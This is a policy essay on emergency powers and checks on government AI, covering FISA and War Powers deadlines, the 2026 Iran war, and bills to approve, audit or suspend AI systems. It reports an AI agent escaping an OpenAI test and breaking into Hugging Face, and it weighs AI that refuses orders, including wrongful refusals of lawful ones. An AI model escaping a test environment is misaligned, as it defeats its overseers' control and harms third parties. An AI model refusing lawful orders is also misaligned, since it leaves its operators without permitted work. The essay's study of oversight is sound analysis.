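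Adding a person can also make a good system's decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. An approval step is therefore most useful where the approver has information the system lacks. The commission opened its hearing with such a case. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

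Ellison could see the man's face, but an officer who sees only the system's own summary of its evidence has nothing to compare it with. If the next recommendation arrives before the officer has finished with this one, approval soon becomes routine. It then adds delay, stops almost nothing and leaves the officer to take the blame. Mysyshyn wanted systems tested under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt them. Such tests could show how often real operators catch a planted error, and a low rate would be a reason to slow the system down or stop counting the approval as a safeguard.

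Some targets can be checked long before a campaign begins. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably fired it. The school stood within 100 yards of an Iranian naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows a wall had separated them since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website. If an old target list caused the strike, the military could have corrected it years before the war, with or without AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had helped pick the target. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when the commission met in September.

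## Can a government act first and be checked afterwards?

Many legal systems let officials act at once when they cannot wait for permission and have no advance authority that fits the situation. The officials then have a few hours or days to get approval from a judge or a parliament, and they must stop if they don't get it. This removes most of the delay in starting an operation, but it does nothing about harm done before the deadline.

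### Five laws with a deadline

The laws in this table cover secret surveillance, police use of AI, troops abroad and general emergency rules.

| Law | What allows action at once | Deadline | Who decides | If approval is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The attorney general finds an emergency and facts that would justify a court order | Application within 7 days | A judge of the surveillance court | Surveillance stops, and the government can barely use what it gathered |
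| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | The person issuing a warrant sees an urgent need for it | Decision within 3 working days | A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge | The warrant ends, and the commissioner may order the material destroyed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (live face recognition and similar tools in public places) | Justified urgency in finding a kidnap victim, stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locating a suspect in a serious crime | Request within 24 hours | A court or an independent authority | Police stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs |
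| Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act 2005 | Imminent danger, or a rescue that public debate would endanger | Request without delay, with no fixed number of days | The Bundestag, the lower house | The troops come home |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that needs urgent new rules because existing law may not be enough | Vote within 7 days of ministers presenting the rules | Both houses of Parliament | The rules lapse, as they do after 30 days in any case |

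The deadlines fall on different people. Under FISA, surveillance ends after seven days without a court order, according to congress.wiki's copy of the statute, so a slow judge hurts the government. The British rules on *Lawful interception of communications* put the deadline on the commissioner. The EU's AI Act gives the police 24 hours to make their request but sets no deadline for the answer, so a search could continue while a judge considers the request, unless national law adds a limit.

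The laws also differ on what happens if approval is refused. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, officials must stop what they are doing under the warrant as soon as they reasonably can, but the commissioner decides whether to have the material destroyed. EU police must stop immediately and delete the material. FISA bars the material from court and restricts other uses of it, with an exception for threats of death or serious injury.

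Governments have also lengthened these deadlines. Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994) shows that FISA then allowed only 24 hours, which Congress later extended to 72 hours and then seven days. The longer period gives lawyers more time to write the application but does not let surveillance start sooner. Britain temporarily extended its deadline from three working days to nine during the pandemic. Officials also use the emergency route more when they feel threatened. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had signed more than 170 emergency FISA authorisations since September 2001, over three times as many as his predecessors had in 23 years.

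In Germany, the Bundestag's vote on a military deployment can come too late to matter. German troops began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, and the last evacuation flights left the next day. In February 2011, German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya, and the government never asked for a vote. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government did not have to ask, because the operation was already over, but did have to inform the Bundestag. Nobody was worse off because the vote was late or missing in these cases, but a short bombing raid could avoid a vote in the same way.

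A strict check on one emergency power does little if a looser statute allows the same thing. The Civil Contingencies Act has some of the tightest limits in the table, but British ministers avoided it during the pandemic. They imposed the first lockdown in England under public health law on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May, 39 days later. Ministers had a legal reason to use public health law, since the Civil Contingencies Act is meant for cases that existing law cannot handle.

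The EU rule has little public record so far, and police can use it only where national law permits this kind of identification.

### Nine hours in May 2007

On 12 May 2007, insurgents ambushed an American patrol south of Baghdad and captured three soldiers. Three days later, US agencies wanted to intercept communications they thought would help find the soldiers. The suspects were in Iraq, but FISA applied because the interception would take place inside the United States. FISA had an emergency procedure for such cases, but the interception still took from 10:00 a.m. to 7:38 p.m. to start.

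The director of national intelligence later gave Congress a timeline, which Associated Press' *OK to spy on kidnappers took 9 hours* (2007) reproduced:

| Step | Time on 15 May | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies met, and the National Security Agency (NSA) told the Justice Department what it needed | 10:00–10:52 | 52 minutes |
| The NSA's general counsel concluded that the case met the emergency requirements | 10:52–12:53 | 2 hours 1 minute |
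| Government lawyers and intelligence officials discussed legal and operational issues | 12:53–5:15 | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| The Justice Department received the formal request, found the attorney general and got his approval | 5:15–7:18 | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Officials passed on the approval and surveillance began | 7:18–7:38 | 20 minutes |

Judges caused none of this delay, because the government had 72 hours after the attorney general's approval to apply to the court. The court had also acted quickly the day before, when it received and granted a related request.

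The Bush administration told Congress that complying with the law had used up valuable time, according to Reuters' *US details wiretap delays in Iraq kidnap case* (2007). Silvestre Reyes, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, disagreed, saying that the emergency provision worked and required only a phone call.

*The case of the 10th Mountain Soldiers and FISA*, a House Intelligence Committee staff memo, is openly partisan but useful on the two hours spent looking for an official to sign the emergency authorization. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales was at a conference in Texas, and the solicitor general, his stand-in, had gone home. The deputy attorney general had announced his resignation the day before, although that alone did not prevent him from signing. Congress had also given the assistant attorney general for national security the power to sign, but the Justice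 Department did not change its own rules to let him use it until 12 June. A duty roster would have prevented most of the delay without a change to the statute.

The four hours of discussion are harder to blame on one side. The Justice Department said that the NSA lawyer's opinion was not enough and that the case raised new legal questions. An emergency authorisation postponed the court's decision but did not lower the standard. Before signing, the attorney general needed probable cause to believe that the targets were agents of a foreign power, and the lawyers knew that a judge would soon examine that finding. Review afterwards can therefore also delay the start, because careful officials try to predict the reviewer's decision. The former head of the department's FISA office testified that approval in a true emergency could be oral and take minutes, so a well-prepared office might have been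 much faster.

A department spokesman made a better argument when he asked why the government needed probable cause to listen to Iraqi insurgents at all. Congress had already removed that requirement for foreign communications in a temporary law that August, and House Democrats also proposed to drop individual warrants for targets abroad. The permanent version of the temporary law became Section 702.

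No one knows whether the nine hours made a difference to the soldiers. The surveillance began three days after the ambush, when other interception was already under way. Searchers found one soldier's body later in May and the remains of the other two in July 2008. Heather Wilson, a Republican member of the committee, said the old law had "compromised American lives", but the timeline shows only that the surveillance started late.

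### Sixty days over Iran

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies the same design to war. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement within 60 days, plus up to 30 more if needed for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorises it. This is a strong check on paper because the deadline takes effect even if Congress does nothing.

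The report on Iran started the 60-day period on 2 March 2026, which made 1 May the deadline, according to CBS News. A ceasefire began on 7 April. On 30 April the Senate voted 50 to 47 against a measure to end the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). The next day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", although the US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports.

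Trump's lawyers had some basis for arguing that hostilities had ended. The bombing had stopped after 38 days, and since 1975 the executive branch has defined hostilities as an active exchange of fire between units. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) replies that Congress chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and meant it to cover a tense confrontation before anyone fires. That intention appears in a committee report but not in the statute, so the executive can dispute it. But even under the narrow definition, it is hard to argue that hostilities had ended, because an American destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April, and on 4 May US forces shot down Iranian missiles and drones and destroyed six speedboats.

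Congress then tried to stop the war itself. The House passed a concurrent resolution on 3 June by 215 to 208, and the Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 to 48. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* calls this the first successful use of that procedure. But since *Chadha*, most lawyers have thought that a concurrent resolution cannot bind the president. Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* reports that a White House official dismissed the Senate vote for that reason and said it passed only because two Republicans were absent. A day later, a separate measure that would have been legally binding failed in the Senate after Trump met Republican senators.

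American strikes resumed on 7 July. Trump reported them in a letter dated 10 July, which his administration regarded as starting a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. Even this second period, counted from the letter, ended on 8 September. The House voted against the war again in July and in September. The Senate rejected one House resolution by 50 to 49 on 24 September and another by 51 to 48 on 19 November, while the war continued, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*.

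Presidents of both parties have found ways around the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorized. Ronald Reagan reported fights with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own 60 days. In 2011 Barack Obama argued that air strikes in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because Libyan forces had little ability to hurt Americans. In November 2025 a Trump official made the same argument about strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, because drones carried out most of them and Americans were too far away for the boats' crews to shoot at. If hostilities require danger to American troops, a president could wage a long campaign with autonomous weapons without triggering the 60-day limit.

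A deadline also has military drawbacks. An enemy who knows that American forces must leave after 60 days has a reason to hold out, and a president may bomb harder to finish in time. But most urgent operations are much shorter. Just Security cites a review of almost 40 reports of hostilities that presidents described as defence or rescue, and in 30 of them the operation ended within a day or two. The article supports bills that would shorten the limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money for unauthorised fighting. The figures cover operations that presidents chose to start, so a future defence might still need longer. In that case Congress could vote, as it did within days in 1941 and 2001.

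The 60-day rule failed mainly because nobody outside the executive had to act on it. A telephone company asked to keep a wiretap running after a FISA authorisation expires has its own legal reason to refuse. No outsider is in that position when a president keeps a fleet at sea. An automatic end to funding would come closer to the wiretap case, because federal law forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided. Congress used a funding ban to stop the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. After the November vote, Senator Tim Kaine said Democrats were considering the same approach in talks over a stopgap budget due by 11 December.

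The courts might still act as a check. An Iranian-American group sued in September 2026, and relatives of people killed in Iran later joined the case. In early December the plaintiffs asked for a quick ruling that the war is unconstitutional, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*. Judges usually avoid such disputes. Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that the resolutions could still matter in court, because some courts have said they might decide a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached an impasse, and a vote by both houses is good evidence of one. The vote also weakens the executive's usual claim that Congress has quietly accepted presidential wars.

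### Who has to find the votes?

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergencies should become harder to continue the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. An ordinary majority of the legislature could then keep the emergency going for about two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. In time, a fairly small minority could end the emergency, and a government that wanted to keep its new powers would have to pass ordinary laws.

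The main objection to Ackerman's rule is that in a long emergency, just over a fifth of the legislators could end measures against a real threat, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. The rising thresholds might also fail to restrain a frightened legislature. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and renewed it six times. The National Assembly approved the first renewal by 551 to 6 and the last, in July 2017, by 137 to 13, which was still 91 per cent in favour. But only about a quarter of the deputies took part in the last vote, so a threshold based on the whole chamber would have ended the emergency.

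South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the idea. It limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of at least 60 per cent of the Assembly's members. During the pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster", under a statute that let a minister renew it month by month, and kept it in place for two years. British ministers had avoided their own strict law in much the same way.

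In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worried that if courts and legislatures keep widening the law to fit each crisis, the wider law will stay afterwards. He would keep the law strict and accept that officials may sometimes break it to prevent a disaster. They would have to admit openly what they had done, and the public would then either ratify it, through a pardon, re-election or a law that pays any damages they owe, or let them face punishment. This resembles Locke's prerogative, except that officials remain personally liable until the public ratifies what they did.

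In an early American example, *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a navy captain who had followed an order had to pay damages for a seizure that the statute did not authorize. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The law stayed the same, the shipowner received compensation, and the captain did not lose money for obeying the order.

This approach works only if officials admit what they did. After September 2001 the Bush administration secretly intercepted communications without the court orders that FISA required, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in December 2005. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. That was a form of ratification, but it came after a leak and almost seven years late. A frightened majority may also forgive what officials did to an unpopular minority. And a president has less to fear than Gross's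 model assumes, because the Supreme Court has given former presidents broad immunity for official acts.

Most proposals to reform the National Emergencies Act are simpler. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which the Heritage Foundation broadly supports, the president could still declare an emergency and act immediately, but the emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would have to renew it every year. The president would therefore need a majority in both houses to continue beyond the first month, whereas at present opponents need two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency over a veto.

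The votes on the Iran war are only a rough guide to how much that rule could change. A majority of the House voted three times in 2026 to end the fighting, so a president who needed the House's approval might well have lost the vote. But members may vote more freely when a resolution has no force. Senator Thom Tillis, who had supported an earlier measure, voted against the November one and told CBS News that it was only a statement, according to *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

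The Heritage Foundation itself acknowledges the main weakness, that a Congress run by the president's party would tend to approve whatever the president declared. It therefore also wants to repeal many of the underlying powers and end every emergency after two years. It takes that limit from the Constitution's rule that Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, even during an invasion. A House speaker could also let a necessary emergency declaration lapse by refusing to hold a vote, though guaranteed votes would reduce that risk.

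The rule would add little work for Congress if it exempted the sanctions programmes. Goitein counts only five emergencies outside the sanctions law between 1976 and 2019, all prompted by sudden events. But exempting the sanctions law, as versions of the bill do, would also exempt the emergencies over Chinese AI and over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. A president could still renew those every year without a vote.

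### A face search and a missile strike

Suppose someone abducts a child in a European capital, and the police want an AI system to look for the child's face on live street cameras. A judge could answer in two hours, but by then a car averaging 80 kilometres an hour could be up to 160 kilometres away. Article 5 lets the police start at once if national law allows such searches and the police have already assessed how the system could affect people's rights.

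If the cameras scan 300,000 faces in a day and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, officers will have to deal with 30 false alerts. Most would mean a few minutes' questioning. If the judge then decides the search was unjustified, the police can switch the system off and delete the results. The harm is mostly reversible, so acting first makes sense.

But deleting the footage does not erase what an officer remembers about who was standing outside a clinic, or change a model that a contractor has already trained on it. The police could also declare a new "emergency" every day and act on each one before a judge rules, much as presidents have divided a war into separate incidents. A judge would be more likely to notice this pattern after seeing the whole series of requests, with the number of false alerts in each, than after seeing only the latest one.

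Suppose an AI system proposes targets for missile strikes and officers approve them quickly. At the pace of the first day in Iran, US forces would have hit 2,000 targets before the 48-hour report to Congress was due. They had hit 13,000 after a month, which is half the time the War Powers Resolution allows.

For strikes like these, review afterwards can protect only the people who have not yet been hit, and the faster the attacks come, the fewer people that is. Suppose an out-of-date list makes one strike in 500 hit a protected building. That would mean four buildings hit after two days at the first day's pace, and 52 after 60 days at the first month's average pace. The 1973 drafters set their limit in days because a war then took time to reach that scale. When AI finds the targets, a limit on the number of strikes would protect more people. Suppose authority lapsed after 200 strikes until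 someone outside the targeting team had compared the results with recent images. At that error rate, the expected number of such mistakes before the first review would be less than one.

The limit would have to exempt missile defence, and even in other operations the pause could lead to deaths if the enemy used it to move its launchers.

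## Which new checks have been proposed, and how much time would they cost?

American law sets no limit on the number of strikes a president may order before someone outside the targeting team reviews them, so Congress would have to create one. Most other ideas for controlling government AI also need a new statute. The most detailed plan, O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), would require Congress to approve each powerful AI system before the executive uses it in its most dangerous work.

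### Congressional approval for each system

The plan is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm the president's senior appointees. Senators do not vote on every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited harm. But an AI system may eventually do the work of a whole department, and O'Keefe argues that its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

Congress would begin by listing the kinds of government work most open to abuse. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of the armed forces at home. A statute would then ban AI from that work by default. To use a particular system, the president would send Congress a proposal describing its models, safeguards and test results, and specifying who could operate it and for what purposes. After negotiation, Congress could pass an ordinary law permitting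 only that system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

Congress would give advance approval to narrow AI tools, which are built for a single job, because they are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to matter. It would do the same for testing and development, since an agency cannot describe a system it has never built. O'Keefe would also fund prototypes generously, partly to attract suppliers who might fear that Congress would reject the finished product. Each approval could carry an expiry date and a list of permitted changes, so that an agency could fix a security flaw without asking again but could not put the system to a riskier use.

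O'Keefe prefers case-by-case approval to general rules because developers make too many design choices for legislators to foresee in a statute. He imagines a system that merges purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Even if the government collected all the data lawfully, it could use the system against its opponents and ignore its allies. Legislators would struggle to write a rule that covers every version of this. They could more easily examine one actual system and ask who sets its priorities and what record it keeps.

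Few members of Congress could judge the answers unaided, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office. It would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995, but the majority and minority would each have their own staff in addition to some shared staff. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems and check others' test results. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive branch's own testers, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

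O'Keefe raises the objection that a gridlocked Congress would leave useful systems unapproved. He replies that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. The precedent is good evidence that Congress may make such detailed decisions, but rations changed far more slowly than software does. Inaction by Congress would also have more effect under this plan. If a House speaker refuses to hold a vote now, the president usually carries on under existing authority, but under the plan the agency would have to go without the system. Guaranteeing a vote within, say, 60 days would partly answer the objection, but members could still vote no for reasons unrelated to the system.

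### An attack that needs an unapproved system

Suppose Congress has adopted the plan, and foreign AI agents then use thousands of hacked home routers to break into the control networks of several American utilities. The government's approved tools cannot keep up with the attack. Engineers have a general-purpose agent that probably could, but Congress has not approved it.

Much of the response could still start at once. Defending a utility's own network is not on O'Keefe's list, so if Congress kept to that list, the new agent could detect intruders there and cut them off. A narrow tool that only recognises the attackers' code would already have approval. Engineers could also test the agent on recorded traffic, but running it across live networks for weeks would not count as a test.

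The ban would stop the FBI from using the agent to search Americans' routers and messages for the attackers, because that is criminal investigation and possibly domestic intelligence. It could also stop Cyber Command from running the agent on networks inside the country. O'Keefe describes no exception for emergencies, so investigators would have to use slower methods until Congress passed a law. Congress has acted within an hour when nearly everyone agreed, but it took 186 days to pass aid to Ukraine.

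In the earlier illustration, there is a 1 per cent risk each month of an attack that would cause a loss of 1,000. If Congress took six quiet months to approve a defensive system, the expected loss would be about 60, while waiting two days during an attack, at 10 an hour, would lead to a loss of 480. Congress would therefore need to write an urgent exception into the original statute. The exception would have to settle several things, and the time limits below are only examples.

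- **Who may use it:** the attorney general, with named stand-ins on a duty roster. In May 2007 officials spent two hours getting a signature for an urgent wiretap.
- **When:** an attack is under way, it threatens lives or essential services, and no approved system can deal with it.
- **Which systems:** only those whose test results the agency has already given to the congressional experts.
- **For what:** finding and stopping this attack. A counterattack or a search for unrelated crimes would need separate authority.
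- **Notice:** Congress receives the decision and the system's logs within 24 hours.
- **End:** authority lapses after 14 days unless Congress passes a law extending it, and the executive cannot restart the period for the same attack.
- **Data:** the agency deletes what it gathered about people with no connection to the attack.

Requiring test results beforehand would save the most time, because evaluation is slow and an agency can do it in peacetime. But agencies might file results for every system they own and wait for an emergency instead of asking for a vote.

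The time limit would also need an enforcer outside the executive, which the War Powers Resolution lacks. O'Keefe's penalties for suppliers could help create one. A company hosting the agent would have a reason to switch it off on the fifteenth day, unless it trusted the president to pardon it. If the agent ran on the government's own classified computers, no outsider could refuse to keep it running.

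### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe had earlier argued for law-following AI, in which developers build government systems to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. Like other trained refusals, this check would add almost no delay to a lawful order, and it could replace some of the human resistance that automation removes.

O'Keefe no longer thinks this is enough by itself. The law has gaps, a capable system will be good at finding them, and exploiting a gap is legal by definition. The crime-finding system above might investigate only the president's critics without breaking any law. AI companies have the same problem with commercial models, and they deal with it by prohibiting some behavior outright and also training the models in what amounts to good character. O'Keefe doubts that a statute could define good character, but he thinks legislators could assess it in a particular system,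 much as senators assess a nominee.

Somebody also has to decide what the law requires. Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this. O'Keefe and colleagues list the growing use of its opinions to protect legally doubtful acts as one of the current strains on the rule of law. If the AI system treated those opinions as binding, the president's lawyers could remove a restriction by writing a memo. If it relied on its own reading of the statutes, the company that trained it would influence military operations in the way Hegseth objected to. Courts could settle the question, but they would seldom do so in time.

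The war with Iran shows how hard this would be. When the 60-day limit expired on 1 May 2026, a targeting system would have kept working under the administration's reading of "hostilities" but refused to work under the broader one. If it had refused, and had no exception for self-defence, American sailors could have died when Iran attacked three days later.

Developers could have the system refuse only plainly illegal orders, which soldiers already have to refuse, and send doubtful orders to a lawyer. That would prevent some massacres but leave most constitutional disputes to people. Mistaken refusals could still outnumber correct ones. If officers gave a system 1,000 orders, one of them plainly unlawful, and it wrongly refused 1 per cent of the lawful ones, it would refuse about ten lawful orders along with the unlawful one. Officers would learn to assume that any refusal was a mistake.

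A rule that a second officer must sign each override would take a few minutes and leave a record for investigators. For missile defence, officers would have to include the legal limits in the conditions they set beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how a military could be sure that an enemy would not exploit built-in limits. An army that knew the system would never fire at an ambulance could paint its launchers to look like ambulances. This could fool human soldiers too, but they can notice what is odd about a particular vehicle, while one successful disguise might fool every copy of a model.

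### Inspectors, automatic reports and tools for the other branches

An inspector general for AI would examine systems and operations afterwards, so during a crisis it would mainly take up staff time spent answering questions. To be useful, the inspector would need the logs, a copy of the model and engineers who could rerun a disputed decision. One office for the whole government could hire a few good engineers instead of spreading them across dozens of agencies, but a president who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have to dismiss only one person. Existing inspectors general know their departments better, and could borrow engineers from the Government Accountability Office.

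Whichever body Congress chose would last longer if it were established by statute. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, compares two investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress set up by law, has investigated accidents for nearly sixty years under both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up on the same model in 2022, was based on an executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusion into American telephone networks.

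Inspectors still have to know what to look for. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report to Congress automatically, either sending designated committees live updates or alerting them to apparent abuse. They also suggest AI auditors that could inspect a system without revealing its secrets. None of this would slow an operation. But at the pace of the first day in Iran, a committee would have received a report every 86 seconds. A daily summary would be more useful, especially if it included the typical time an officer spent on each target before approving it, which the Pentagon has not published for Maven.

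The executive would object that a live feed of military operations would help foreign spies, and that a model might misclassify a lawful secret operation as a crime and expose it. Sending the summary a day late, to cleared staff only, would reduce both risks. It is harder to prevent an agency from changing what the system counts. Congress would need its own experts to test the reporting software, and the right to retest it after each update.

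O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically. If a system stopped when it received a verified order, an injunction would take effect within seconds. But an enemy could switch off a defence by forging an order. Higher courts also overrule judges. In the steel case, an appeals court suspended Judge Pine's order a day after he made it. A judge could reduce the harm from an order that is later overruled by delaying it for a few hours so that the government could appeal.

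AI could also give judges and legislators technical help. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer to the executive if their expertise were comparable to the executive's. Such expertise would weaken Posner and Vermeule's case for deference, but judges would still lack whatever evidence the government withheld.

### Three bills on military AI

Three Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 to write limits on military AI into law, as MeriTalk reported in June. None had become law by early December, and all three will lapse when this Congress ends in January, though their sponsors can introduce them again. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such limits in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027.

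Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar the Pentagon from letting AI authorise a nuclear launch, or letting autonomous systems carry out lethal strikes without human authorisation. The nuclear ban would cause no delay if, as the Pentagon maintains, people already make every such decision. The delay from the other ban would depend on how much one authorisation can cover. If a ship's captain could authorise fire at anything that met set conditions, the ship could defend itself as quickly as it does now. Approving each shot separately would be too slow against a swarm that included crewed aircraft.

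Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, from June, would require a named commander to keep "ultimate authority" over any use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. A commander who set the conditions in advance could probably claim to have kept that authority, so the requirement would cause little delay but might also restrain very little. The bill would also require records of how forces chose their targets, which would be more useful because investigators could compare the records with the results. It would protect whistleblowers, and its limits would apply to Pentagon help to other agencies, making it harder to lend the police a forbidden surveillance tool.

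The HALO Act would cause delay mainly by requiring a new review whenever a weapon's AI changed significantly. The Pentagon wants to use new models within 30 days of their release. With several releases a year, a weapon could be under review most of the time. Keeping the old version in service during the review would avoid a gap, unless the update fixed a weakness that an enemy had already found.

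Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, also from June, would restrict AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions". The approval requirement is the most likely of these provisions to cause deaths through delay. On 11 September 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft took at least 16 minutes to get from the vice president to the air defence sector. Most of the delay would disappear if a senior official could approve a class of actions beforehand.

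Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI sifts data in seconds and lets leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", while people remain responsible for using force. None of the three bills would stop AI from sifting data. If people already make the decisions, as Cooper says, the bills would mostly prevent a later defence secretary from quietly changing that practice. The best argument against the bills is that an enemy's weapons might one day be too fast for people to make those decisions in time, while Congress could not agree to amend the law. A temporary waiver that the Pentagon had to report to Congress would cover that case.

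### Who could stop a private model?

Several other bills target AI companies and would give the executive more power, including the power to evaluate or block private models. An administration could use that power against a real danger. It could also use it against a company for limiting government use of its models, or block a model that the government's own cyber defenders needed.

The executive has already stopped a model without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found the order too complicated to apply person by person and withdrew the models from every customer. The Cato Institute called the evaluation behind the order obscure and debatable, and said the government had never used this form of export control before.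 *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had lifted the controls by the start of July.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three most comprehensive bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The table also includes two narrower bills, described in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk).

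| Bill | Who could block or stop a model | How fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | At once, if the danger is imminent | In House committees; its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Before release, by withholding approval | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
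| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Before release, or by emergency order | Discussion draft of 2 December, with one Republican backer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model | Within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | In two House committees |

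The FRONTIER Act has the most fully described emergency power. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill lets the Commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or loss of control. A provisional order can skip the usual notice to the company if time is short, and it expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing where the government must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order.

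Those are better protections than Anthropic had in June. But two orders in a row could last a total of 135 days, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. The expiry date would protect many companies more than the right to appeal, because the orders could end before a court ruled on them.

The report of an incident could take longer to arrive than the emergency order that follows it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 hours to tell the police if someone may be about to die or be seriously injured. Earlier that month, an AI agent had escaped from an OpenAI test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Reporting within 72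 hours might have shortened that gap, but an agent can do its damage in minutes, so an emergency order would be more likely to prevent the next attack than to stop the first. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for a report, and it is unclear whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

*Congress moves at tech pace* finds gaps in the oversight of the Commerce Department. The bill's new under secretary would have no fixed term, Senate confirmation or dedicated funding, and could not compel companies to provide documents. The Commerce secretary would not have to act on a warning, so one friendly to the industry could ignore it. A hostile secretary could also act on a weak warning. The under secretary and the secretary would both answer to the president. The bill would at least make this procedure the only way for any federal official,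 including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. A president could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, as with the supply-chain-risk designation.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to check the government's own use of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The act also does not guarantee that a suspended model would stay available for cyber defence. The secretary could impose partial restrictions instead of a suspension, and should have to consider doing so before suspending a model that defenders are using during an attack.

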